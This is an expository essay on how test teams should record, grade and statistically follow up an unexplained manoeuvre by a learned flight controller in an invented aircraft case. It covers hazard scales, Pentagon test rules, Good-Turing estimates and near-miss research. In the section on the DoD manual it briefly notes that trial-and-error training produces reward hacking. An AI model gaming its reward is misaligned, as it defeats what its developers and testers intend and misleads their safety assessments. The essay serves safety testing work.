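The standard is for road vehicles, but its division of scenarios is a good way to check what the aircraft team has learned. A scenario includes the conditions that set off the behaviour. The team has a recording of the turn but doesn't know those conditions, so it can't write them down, recreate them or look for them on other routes. The turn therefore belongs with the unknown scenarios, and the team also hasn't determined whether it is hazardous. This classification is useful for planning the search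 for a cause, but a manager can't use it to judge how urgent the problem is.

### The climbing turn under two schemes

Suppose, as before, that the aircraft costs $1 million and flies where it cannot hurt anyone. Losing it is then a Critical mishap under MIL-STD-882E. Suppose also that it will fly 1,000 times in its life, that the controller makes the turn on one flight in 300, and that the aircraft spends 0.02% of its flying time (less than a second an hour) close enough to a hillside for the turn to destroy it.

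If the turn comes at random moments, the chance of losing the aircraft during its life is about 0.07%. An appendix to the standard gives one in a million to 0.1% as an example range for Remote, so the hazard is Remote. A Critical hazard at that level is a Medium risk.

Now suppose that a sharp gust sets off the turn, and that on the aircraft's service routes such gusts occur only beside hills. If the aircraft still meets one on one flight in 300, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 96%. This makes the hazard Frequent (a chance of 10% or more) and the risk High. If the flat test range is as gusty as those routes, the test flights cannot distinguish between the two suppositions, because the turn would occur on about one flight in 300 under either.

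The software scales can produce a High risk rating even if the turn occurs at random. Before the turn, the team could reasonably have classed the controller as semi-autonomous, because the run-time monitor could step in. But the turn stayed within the monitor's limits, and the same turn towards a hillside might not trigger the monitor until too late. The controller is therefore effectively autonomous for this hazard, which moves a Critical hazard from index 2 to index 1. If the reviewers also decide that reading the code does not amount to analysing a trained model, the required work is incomplete and the team has to record the risk as High.

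Under the JPL ratings, the loss of the aircraft is presumably a major effect, so the effect rating is 3. The cause is unknown and there is no fix, so the rating for cause and fix is 4. With these ratings, the report gets a red flag.

| What the team assumes | MIL-STD-882E | JPL ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The turn comes at random moments | Medium | 3 and 4, red flag |
| Gusts beside hills set it off | High | 3 and 4, red flag |
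| Any cause, with the software analysis incomplete | High | 3 and 4, red flag |
| The aircraft avoided a bird that no sensor recorded | Medium, or no entry at all | 3 and 4, red flag |

The military grade depends on an assumption that the team chooses. A team that wants to resume flying can get a grade of Medium by assuming that the turn is random, and nobody can show that the assumption is wrong. The red flag, however, stays until someone learns more about the turn. For example, if footage from an onboard camera showed a bird on a collision course, the team would know the cause and have nothing to fix, so it could close the report with a rating of 1.

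The JPL scheme can leave a project manager with no way to choose among warnings. A learned controller may produce dozens of behaviours that nobody can explain, and if each could conceivably destroy the aircraft, they all get a red flag. Even poor estimates of probability would put them in some order.

A programme can use both, because MIL-STD-882E sets only the minimum contents of a hazard log and a team can add the cause-and-fix rating as an extra field. A manager would then see "Medium, cause unknown, no fix" for the climbing turn and "Medium, cause known, fix certain" for the valve, and could ask for more evidence about the turn.

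### What the Pentagon requires

The main US military rule on operational testing of learned systems is Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (title shortened), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational tests, which show whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests of survivability and lethality. Many early test flights would come under developmental testing instead.

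The manual requires the test team to "document unexpected or emergent behavior" and to record any issues it discovers, so that they can inform later test plans. The organisations that run the tests must also document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. The glossary defines emergent behaviour as unexpected, which blurs a useful distinction between the two terms, but this matters little here because the team must document both.

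The document has no scale for grading what the team records and doesn't specify who may stop a test. Its closest rule lets test organisations decide when to repeat a readiness review, for example after a significant disruption to the programme. Unexpected behaviour in flight might count as such a disruption, at their discretion. For most duties in planning, running and reporting tests, the Department of Defense refers to a broader document, DoD Instruction 5000.98. On an Air Force Test Center range, the hold procedure would provide the authority to stop a test.

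The manual does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) or "other advanced types of AI". The Department intends to add these when test procedures for them mature. Whether the duty to document covers the hypothetical aircraft therefore depends on how its developers trained the controller. The manual can apply if the model learned by copying recorded flights by human pilots, but not if it learned by trial and error in a simulator, even though the turn looks the same from the ground.

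Holding back detailed test methods that nobody has worked out yet is reasonable, but a team can record a surprise without a mature method. The exemption covers systems trained by trial and error, the kind of training that produces reward hacking, so the record would be especially valuable for them. The exemption was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the Pentagon's new name, showed the December 2024 edition with no changes. A team working on an exempt system can keep the same record voluntarily.

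### A record that somebody else can use

In conventional aviation software, designers sometimes choose behaviour that the requirements do not specify. McCormick and colleagues explain that designers must report such behaviour to the system safety team, which can add a requirement if the behaviour is dangerous. Nobody chose the climbing turn, so no designer could have reported it. The test record is the safety team's first chance to learn about it.

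The record has to make sense to an engineer who joins the programme two years later, when the people who saw the turn have left. An entry might look like this (the follow-up work is invented, like the rest of the case):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Abrupt climbing turn on run 212 of 300. No limit broken. Monitor did not intervene. |
| Model version | Locked copy of the trained controller, with a code that changes if anyone alters the file |
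| Training | Versions of the training data and training program, settings, random seed |
| Aircraft and conditions | Hardware, other software, sensor calibration, wind, position of the sun, why the airspace was empty |
| Inputs and sensor logs | Raw sensor data, the data that reached the controller, its internal states and commands, all with times |
| Written prediction | Bank angle below 20 degrees on the straight part of the route, dated the day before |
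| Attempts to reproduce | Turn appeared in 40 of 40 replays of the recorded inputs, and in none of 60 further flights |
| Competing explanations | Bird, sun glint, gust, with an observation that would count against each |
| Dissenting views | One reviewer opposes further flights, because hills may make the turn more likely |
| Status | Cause unknown, no fix |

The team needs to keep the trained model itself because, as the Department of Defense reminds testers, training again on the same data may produce a different one. Reusing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, removes some of this variation. But parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these small differences can grow over a long training run.

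In many programmes the contractor holds these files. The Department advises its test organisations to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to the training data, the trained parameters and the training settings. They have to do this before testing starts, because a contractor has less reason to share the files once its controller has behaved unexpectedly.

Sensor logs are most useful if they include the data exactly as it reached the controller. Camera images are usually resized and filtered first, and a fault in that step would not show in the original image. The team should also keep full logs from a sample of ordinary flights. For example, if the camera recorded the same glint of sunlight just before the unexpected turn and on 40 flights without a turn, glint alone cannot explain the turn. The team could not learn this from the log of the unusual flight alone.

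Each explanation should be recorded with an observation that would count against it. For example, "possibly a bird" can stay in a file for years unless the entry includes a prediction that someone can check in an afternoon, such as that the forward camera should show a moving object in the ten seconds before the turn.

The record also needs to give the reasons for any dissent. McCormick and colleagues recommend identifying the assumptions, models or methods behind a disagreement between safety experts. Later readers learn little from a note that one reviewer voted against resuming flights. In the invented record, the reviewer thinks that hills may make the turn more likely, while colleagues assume that it is random. This difference determines whether the risk is rated Medium or High, and the team could investigate it in simulation.

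The concept of "event risk" in MIL-STD-882E is useful for the risk entries. It means the risk of a hazard for a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test. A team that applies it strictly cannot carry a grade over from one trained model to the next without a new assessment.

### When the behaviour does not come back

Engineers often close a report with "could not reproduce". For a learned system, this label can cover quite different results. One is a failed replay, in which the team feeds the recorded inputs to the saved model on the ground and the unexpected turn doesn't appear. The record is then probably missing something, such as the exact timing of the inputs or whatever the controller had stored from earlier in the flight. This result is a reason to improve the recording equipment, but it gives little evidence about what caused the turn.

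A repeat flight without the turn is weak evidence too. The conditions are difficult to recreate, and the turn may just be rare. An unchanged controller that makes the turn on one flight in 300 has about a 72% chance of completing 100 more flights without it. A glint, a passing bird and a flaw in the controller are all still possible causes after such a result.

Reproducing the turn does not establish its cause either, although it helps a great deal. The 40 successful replays in the invented record show that the saved inputs and the saved model are enough to produce the turn. The team can edit the inputs, for instance by removing the bright patch from the camera image, and see whether the turn goes away. That can show what the controller reacted to, but not why it learned to react that way or what else might cause the turn.

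"Fixed by retraining" is a more persuasive label because the turn stopped after the team changed something. Suppose the developers add 5,000 examples of calm flight in low sun and retrain the controller, and the new model flies straight in the replay. The examples may have corrected a fault, but retraining on any data might have changed the model just enough that these exact inputs no longer trigger the turn while slightly different ones still do. And if the original controller had turned to avoid a real bird, the developers may have trained it to ignore birds.

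A simple comparison, requiring computing time but no flying time, would help separate these possibilities. The developers could train ten controllers on the old data with different random seeds, train ten more with the new examples added, and run all twenty through the replay. If the turn disappears from most of the controllers trained on the old data, there is little reason to credit the new examples. If it persists in most of those controllers but disappears from those trained with the new examples, the examples probably made the difference, at least for these inputs.

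NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2000) lists conditions for closing a problem report, several of which are hard to meet for a retrained controller. The analysis must address the problem, and the fix must address both the analysis and the problem, so a team that retrained without any analysis fails the first condition. The analysis must also cover effects on other items, which for a retrained controller means every other manoeuvre it performs. Finally, the item must pass the test that exposed the problem. One pass is informative for a valve that fails every time, but it is almost no evidence that a turn seen once in 300 flights has been fixed, and the number of flights needed must be determined statistically.

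After a team retrains the controller, the accurate rating on the JPL scale is 4, because the team can't be certain that the turn won't recur. To justify a 2, which means an unknown cause with a certain fix, the team would need a change that works whatever the cause was. Devoid and Middendorf recommend guardrails, software controls that block outputs outside set bounds. A guardrail that caps the bank angle makes the turn gentler but doesn't rule it out. Handing control to a conventional autopilot whenever the aircraft is near a hillside comes much closer to justifying a 2, because the learned controller could then make the same turn only where there is nothing to hit.

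## What the statistics say about further testing after a surprise

Suppose the test execution authority lets the team fly the same controller again, at a height where another climbing turn could do no damage. The team wants to know how often the turn happens, so someone must decide how many flights are enough. Statistical methods give a definite number, but only under assumptions that a learned system often breaks.

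### The rule of three

The simplest case is a record with no surprises. Let p be the true chance that the controller makes the turn on any one flight. The chance of a flight without the turn is then 1 − p, and if the flights are independent, the chance of n such flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A high value of p would make a long clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies

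(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For 300 flights without a turn, the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

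The invented aircraft made one turn in 300 flights. The team therefore needs the value of p at which a record with at most one turn would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.74/n, so the bound rises to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the team needs about 474 flights in all, which means 174 more without a turn. Each further turn adds to the total:

| Turns seen | 95% upper bound after 300 flights | Total flights needed for a bound of 1% |
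|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 474 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 775 |

One event gives little information about a rate. The simplest estimate is one in 300, but the true rate could be as high as one in 63. It could also be far lower, since a controller that makes the turn on average once in 5,800 flights would have about a 5% chance of making it at least once in 300.

This uncertainty can change the risk grade. The MIL-STD-882E grade of Medium for a turn that comes at random moments was based on the observed rate of one in 300. Using the upper bound of 1.6% per flight instead raises the chance of losing the aircraft over its 1,000 flights from 0.07% to about 0.3%. That moves the hazard from Remote to Occasional and the risk from Medium to Serious, without any new information about the controller.

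This method is impractical for demonstrating very low rates. Showing that something happens less than once in 100,000 flights takes about 300,000 flights without it. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. For a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, he would test for 300 million to a billion miles. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

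The team also has to decide what to count, preferably before the flights begin. If it waits for a surprise and then counts "abrupt climbing turns", it has picked that category because the category already contains an event. The team can avoid this problem by counting every flight that departs from the written prediction, but then it also has to count the other oddities in the record.

### What has to be true of the flights

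The calculation assumes the flights are independent. Suppose the team flew its 300 flights on ten days, 30 a day, and the turn depends entirely on the weather that day. The team then has ten independent observations, not 300. Even if it had seen no turns, the 95% upper bound on the share of days with weather that causes the turn would be about 26%.

Flying ten aircraft for 30 flights each has a similar drawback, because Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) doubt that copies with the same software defects fail independently. If all ten aircraft fly through the same gust, they may all turn or none may.

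Splitting one flight into many short decisions also does not automatically produce a larger sample of independent trials. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss safety monitors that repeatedly decide whether to let a vehicle carry on. They consider independence approximate at best, because successive decisions may depend on each other.

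The test flights must also be representative of the use the team wants to draw conclusions about. If 5% of the test flights are gusty but 50% of service flights will be, the test record understates how often a gust-driven turn will occur. If the team knows that gusts matter, it can correct for this by working out a separate rate for gusty flights, but it would have only 15 such flights to work with. If it does not know what matters, it cannot choose the correction. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, warn that testers cannot draw inferences about untested scenarios when a system's decision-making is hidden from them.

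The method also relies on an accurate record of what happened. Salako and Muhammad show that a log of when a system failed, but not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. For the aircraft, it matters whether an error was a climb with nothing to avoid or a failure to climb when there was something to avoid. If the log records both as "anomaly", the assessor can't tell which is becoming more common.

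Finally, the system must stay the same, a condition that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also sets for reliability claims. This is hard in practice because developers keep changing the software. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that self-driving cars may be updated as often as every week, and that each update could invalidate the experience gathered before it.

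Retraining the controller after the turn breaks this condition. The team flew all 300 flights with the old model, which it no longer intends to use, and has not flown the new one.

### How much testing a repaired system needs

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) found a flaw in a proposal for testing the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The proposal was similar to treating the repaired controller as a new system and making it pass the same 300-flight test, which seems a natural approach.

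The reactor's owner wanted to show that the software would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning situations in which it must shut the reactor down. About 4,600 simulated demands without a failure would give 99% confidence. If the software failed during the test, the developers would have to find and remove the fault. One view was that the repaired software should then go through the same test again. This looked cautious because it gave no credit for the demands the software had handled correctly before the failure.

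Littlewood and Wright objected that simply repeating the same test after a failure ignores the failure. A failure early in the test suggests that the developers did poor work or that the problem is unusually hard, and both are reasons to expect more faults. Besides, anyone who repeats the same test often enough will eventually get a pass, even if nobody repairs anything. A controller that makes the unexpected turn on 1% of flights has about a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without making it. If a team keeps retraining the controller to no effect and testing it again, it will pass after 20 attempts on average.

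Their alternative uses Bayesian statistics. Before the test, the assessor treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates this view as results come in. After each failure and repair, the assessor calculates how many more successful demands it would take to meet the requirement, given all the results so far.

The answer depends on how the assessor words the requirement. It can be a limit on the failure probability, such as 99% confidence that it is below one in 1,000. Or it can be a prediction, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Both start with the same test, but they soon diverge:

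| Failures so far | Total demands needed to meet the limit | Total demands needed to meet the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the requirement is a limit, the length of the second test depends heavily on when the failure occurred. After a failure on demand 1,000, the repaired software needs 5,635 more successes, which is harder than the original test. But after a failure on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033, so the system gets an easier test because it failed. If the requirement is a prediction, the second test is always harder than the first.

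Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction, partly for this reason. They also argue that users need to know how high the failure probability might be if it exceeds the limit, which the limit alone doesn't show. Someone who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below one in 1,000 still leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and in that case it could be anything up to certainty.

In the invented case, suppose the team had stopped after the turn on run 212 and retrained the controller. If the requirement is to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the team needs 474 flights in all, so the new controller has to complete only about 262 without a turn, fewer than the original 300. A prediction-based requirement with a similar starting point is a 95% chance of 16 flights without a turn. Meeting it takes 303 flights without a turn at the outset, but 616 in all after one turn, so the new controller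 has to complete 404 without a turn.

These rules do not fit retraining very well. Littlewood and Wright calculate as if the repair makes no difference to the failure probability. They give it no credit because software faults differ by orders of magnitude in how much they contribute to unreliability, and the one just removed may have contributed almost nothing. But they admit that their model does not allow for a repair that makes the software worse, and that it is therefore not conservative enough. Making the controller worse is one of the main risks of retraining it.

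The requirement of 404 flights is still reasonable. Even if the team discards all the old flights, 404 clean flights by the new controller give a bound of about 0.7% by the rule of three. With 262 flights, the bound is about 1.1%, which misses the target unless the team also counts flights by the old controller. A sensible minimum is therefore the full original test on the new version alone, with an extra penalty for the earlier surprise.

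A team with a deadline might try another way to use the old flights as evidence. Salako and Muhammad mention work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on using safe operation before a change to argue for safety afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. For the retrained controller, that assumption is in dispute. *Safety Case Templates* describes a more general version of this approach, in which Bayesian methods can reduce the test mileage to a feasible level if an assessor is already fairly confident in a vehicle's reliability. After an unexplained turn, the assessor has less reason to be confident.

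### The chance of a new kind of surprise

The Good-Turing estimate helps with behaviour that the aircraft has not yet shown, whereas knowing how often the climbing turn recurs does not. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War.

The team first sorts its flights by the kind of behaviour they showed, with normal flight as one kind. It then counts the kinds that appear exactly once. The chance that the next flight will show a new kind is about

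(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

If the 300 flights are shuffled into a random order, the last one shows a behaviour absent from the other 299 only if that behaviour appears once in the whole record. The probability of this is the number of kinds of behaviour seen once, divided by 300. The same estimate works for the next real flight because it is in almost the same position, with 300 flights before it instead of 299.

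Suppose the log covers 300 flights, 12 of them odd. On five the aircraft drifted on landing, and on three the engine responded late. The other four each showed a different behaviour: the climbing turn, an unprompted descent, a needless circle and a brief roll the wrong way. Because four kinds appear only once, the chance of a new kind on the next flight is about 4/300, or 1.3%. The team should expect roughly one new kind of surprise in the next 100 flights.

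Now suppose the 12 odd flights consist of three kinds, each seen four times. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The true chance is presumably a little higher, but the team has good reason to think it has seen most of what the controller does under these conditions. Both logs contain the same number of odd flights, so counting them alone can mislead.

If the climbing turn is the only odd flight in the record, the estimate is 1/300, which is very rough because it rests on a single event. It also depends on how the team labels behaviour. If the team treats left and right climbing turns as separate kinds, it will have more kinds seen once, so it has to settle the labels before calculating the estimate. The estimate covers only how often new behaviour will appear, not how dangerous it will be.

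### Why fixing each surprise may achieve little

Most developers respond to a surprise by fixing it and testing again. Koopman uses two imaginary test programmes to show when this works. In each, a developer tests a self-driving car for a billion miles, and the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, or about 1,000 surprises in all.

In the first programme there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times and may be able to fix them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles, so the developer sees only about 1% of them. After the developer fixes all of those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, compared with every 1 million miles before.

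The Good-Turing estimate distinguishes these programmes. With 100 kinds seen about ten times each, almost none will appear exactly once. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 or so surprises will be of a kind seen only once. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one new kind every 1.01 million miles, the same as Koopman's figure for the car after all the repairs. The two figures match because, if every repair works and does nothing else, the only surprises left are of kinds not yet seen.

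The second programme resembles a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very large number of rare events add up to a substantial share of the total. Real surprises probably differ in how common they are, whereas those in each of Koopman's examples are equally common. More plausibly, there are a few common kinds, which the team finds and fixes quickly, and many rare ones. Progress would then look good for a while and level off. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman argued that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a LessWrong essay, makes the same case against step-by-step improvement in general.

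Only data can show whether surprises follow such a distribution, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his slide. A test team can collect some evidence by updating its Good-Turing estimate every 50 flights or so. If the estimate falls steadily, the team is running out of new surprises. If it hardly changes while the team keeps fixing problems, the tail is probably heavy.

The strongest objection to Koopman's arithmetic is that one repair may remove many kinds of surprise. If the aircraft turned because it handles gusts badly, training it on a wide variety of gusts could prevent hundreds of problems the team has never seen. Koopman accepts part of this, since he expects it to help if developers generalise from what they observe to whole classes of unusual situations. But his arithmetic is also optimistic, because it assumes that every repair works. In a more recent essay, *Edge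 Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that training a vehicle to handle a situation may fail to fix even that situation. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses.

One rare situation can also affect a whole fleet at once. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of Waymo's taxis stalled and blocked traffic when a power cut hit a city in December. By then the company had claimed 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. A statistician could count the power cut as one event or as hundreds, and the estimated rate would be hundreds of times higher in the second case.

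Koopman concludes that a vehicle must recognise when it is facing something new and stay safe. He says this problem is far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Handing the invented aircraft to a conventional autopilot near hillsides does not depend on recognising that a situation is new, so it also protects against surprises that nobody has seen.

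### How accelerated evaluation works

If rare situations are the problem, testers can make them happen more often in simulation. This is called accelerated evaluation, though the term does not refer to shortening the calendar time for testing. A simulator full of emergencies will greatly exaggerate the accident rate, and importance sampling is a way to correct for this.

Suppose an engineer has a simulator in which a violent gust occurs on one flight in 1,000. The controller hits a hillside on one in ten of those flights and never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate in the simulator is therefore one in 10,000, which is about how often the engineer will see a crash if she runs ordinary flights.

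Instead, she makes the gust occur on half of the simulated flights. In 1,000 flights she gets about 500 gusts and 50 crashes. She then gives each crash a weight, which is the normal probability of a gust divided by the probability she used:

0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

Fifty crashes, each with a weight of 0.002, count as 0.1 of a crash. Dividing by 1,000 flights gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need about 526,000 flights to reach the same precision, so the method is more than 500 times faster.

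The engineer in this example already knew that gusts cause crashes. Engineers usually don't know the dangerous conditions in advance, so practical methods are adaptive. They run some simulations, then sample more of the conditions that brought the vehicle close to an accident. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including its learned components, on a simulated highway. They reported estimating its accident probability 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random simulation.

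In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues reported a much larger gain: their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous moves at critical moments. To make this training practical, they removed the long uneventful stretches of driving, which would have far outnumbered the few moments that mattered. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, adding the simulated traffic to what it perceived. The two results come from different methods, scenarios and baselines, so the figures do not show how much the field improved between 2018 and 2023.

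A developer can't rely on the same dangerous scenarios after retraining. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that a fixed set of scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence, because regular updates change how a vehicle fails. In the example, retraining might fix the problem with gusts but create one with steady crosswinds. If the engineer keeps simulating mostly gusts, she may see very few crashes and underestimate the risk, so she needs to repeat the search for dangerous scenarios with every new version.

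### Situations that the simulator leaves out

The weights in importance sampling come from the simulator's assumptions about how often things happen. If gusts really occur on one flight in 200, the engineer's estimate is five times too low. Once she finds out the real frequency, she can correct the estimate fairly easily by changing the weights, without running the simulations again.

The frequency of extreme events is hard to estimate, however. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that driving models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, even when fitted to real data, largely because they represent rare behaviour badly. Many use a bell curve to model how far drivers deviate from their usual behaviour, which makes large deviations extremely rare. Under a bell curve, one driver in 44 deviates by more than two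 standard deviations in a given direction, but only about one in 32,000 deviates by more than four. Under a power law in which doubling the size of a deviation makes it 16 times rarer, the second figure would be about one in 700.

The paper proposes a shifted power law with one or two adjustable numbers. The law closely fitted large sets of data on human and automated driving, and did significantly better than models based on the bell curve. It should make accelerated evaluation more trustworthy for the behaviour it describes, but it can't add a cause of accidents that the simulator doesn't contain.

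Suppose that low sun also makes the aircraft's controller turn into a hillside on one flight in 10,000, and that the engineer's simulator has no sun. The real crash rate is then one in 5,000, but running more simulated flights will only give her a more precise estimate of one in 10,000. Weighting the results can't correct this, because the simulator produces no sun-related crashes to weight. The reported speed-up factors therefore apply only to risks that the simulator includes.

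The climbing turn may mean that the model is missing something. Suppose the team runs 100,000 simulated flights, in the same mixture of conditions as the real ones, and finds no departure of that size from its prediction. By the rule of three, the rate in the simulator is below 0.003%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such departure in 300 real flights is less than 1%. Either the team was very unlucky or the simulated flights differ from the real ones in some way that matters.

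If the turn does appear in the simulator, the team can look for the conditions that trigger it, simulate them more often and estimate how often the turn would lead to a crash. If it does not appear, the team should not use the simulator to argue that the turn is harmless. A precise estimate of one crash in 10,000 flights is not very reassuring when the rate of unexplained turns in real flights could be as high as 1.6%. Not all of those turns would lead to a crash, but the simulator cannot show what share would.

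The simulator may not even show whether the turn was a mistake. Salako and Muhammad explain that a safe outcome after a vehicle brakes does not show that braking was necessary, because braking changed what happened next. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. For the aircraft, this means simulating straight flight through the same airspace. If the simulator leaves out birds, straight flight will always look safe, so the turn will always look unnecessary.

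Defenders of simulation can fairly reply to some of this that these methods are meant to find surprises, and that a surprise in simulation does almost no harm. A team that paused its whole programme every time a search found one would be penalising itself for testing well. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes a simulation tool that naval test facilities used on uncrewed underwater vehicles. It searches for places where a small change in the test conditions causes a large change in behaviour, as when moving an obstacle slightly might make a vehicle abandon its mission. The tool identified environmental triggers for faults in the vehicles' safety behaviour, and the team used the results to design field tests, which they carried out on a real vehicle.

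That reply is convincing for surprises that the simulator produces. They show that the engineers did not fully understand the controller, but they give no reason to doubt the model of the environment. The climbing turn happened in flight, and no simulation had predicted it, so it may be evidence against both the engineers' understanding of the controller and the model of the environment. The team should also leave surprises found by deliberate search out of its rule-of-three and Good-Turing calculations, because the search uses simulations chosen to be difficult. Unexpected behaviour in 12 of 300 such simulations does not imply a 4% rate in normal use.

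Mullins also trained models to imitate a vehicle's control software so that simulations could run faster than real time. A model trained on ordinary flights could reproduce the other 299 flights of the invented aircraft well but never make the turn, so testers would have to check any search's results on the real controller.

Porter and colleagues accept that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They suggest that such a system, like a trainee doctor, should first do low-risk work under supervision, while also recording what it would have done with its riskier abilities. The aircraft could fly ordinary routes under a conventional autopilot while the learned controller receives the same sensor data and logs the commands it would have given. This would produce hundreds of real encounters with sun, birds and gusts without letting the controller steer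 near a hillside. The logs would not show where the aircraft would have ended up, because the controller's first command that differed from the autopilot's would have changed all the later sensor data. But if the controller commanded a sudden climb again, the team would have a second example to study, with a recording of what was in front of the aircraft.

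## Experiments on how people judge near misses under schedule pressure

Extra flights after the climbing turn are useful only if somebody treats the turn as a warning. The aircraft stayed within its limits and finished the task, so the team could easily count the run as another success. Researchers have studied this kind of judgement in experiments, mostly by giving people written scenarios and asking them to rate someone's decision or make one themselves.

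### Close calls that count as successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager in a story. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and after a success, but differently after a failure. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference, though it was not necessarily large.

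Luck prevented the failure in the near-miss version, but the manager got credit for it. In a test programme, a manager who gets full credit for a lucky flight has little reason to spend a week investigating it.

In another set of experiments, participants chose between options that differed in risk. In one, Dillon and Tinsley presented data on failures and gave only some participants an extra paragraph about near misses. Across the experiments, people with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

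Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They had considered the alternative explanation that these participants were just learning from experience, since surviving a danger can be evidence that it is smaller than it looked. An engineer who felt safer in this way could enter the right number on a risk form and still approve the next flight too readily.

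A safe outcome justifies some reassurance, but only a little. Suppose the team thinks the chance that a climbing turn on a service route would destroy the aircraft is either 10% or 50%, and considers both equally likely. The average estimated risk is 30%. If the aircraft makes the turn once and survives, Bayes' rule lowers that average to about 24%.

But the team has also learned that the turn can happen. Before the flight, it might have expected the turn on one in 10,000 flights, and one in 300 is now a better guess. The safe ending lowers the estimated chance that a turn destroys the aircraft from 30% to 24%, but the estimated chance of losing the aircraft on any one flight still rises 27-fold, from 0.003% (30% of one in 10,000) to about 0.08% (24% of one in 300). If the turn happened over a flat range with cleared airspace, the aircraft was bound to survive, so the team should keep the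 30% estimate.

How people interpret a near miss can affect whether they become more careful or take more risks. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig threatened by a storm. They defined a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful.

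The test log could record the climbing turn as "Brief deviation, all limits respected, task completed", which presents it as a disaster that did not occur, or as "Unexplained climb into airspace that happened to be empty", which presents it as one that almost did. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the person who writes the entry may unintentionally influence the decision about the next flight. But the more alarming description would make a sensible manoeuvre look like a fault if the controller was avoiding a real bird, and a team that described every oddity this way would soon stop reacting to the descriptions.

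### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People may see near misses as successes because of outcome bias, a more general tendency to rate a decision more highly when it turned out well, even if the outcome is no evidence of whether the decision was sensible.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 undergraduates rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap in ratings was 0.70.

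Each student saw both versions of every pair, spaced apart in the questionnaire. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. Those who read about a success gave ratings 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read about a failure, depending on whether the physician or the patient had made the decision. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the success group would give a higher rating than a random member of the failure group about 71% to 78% of the time.

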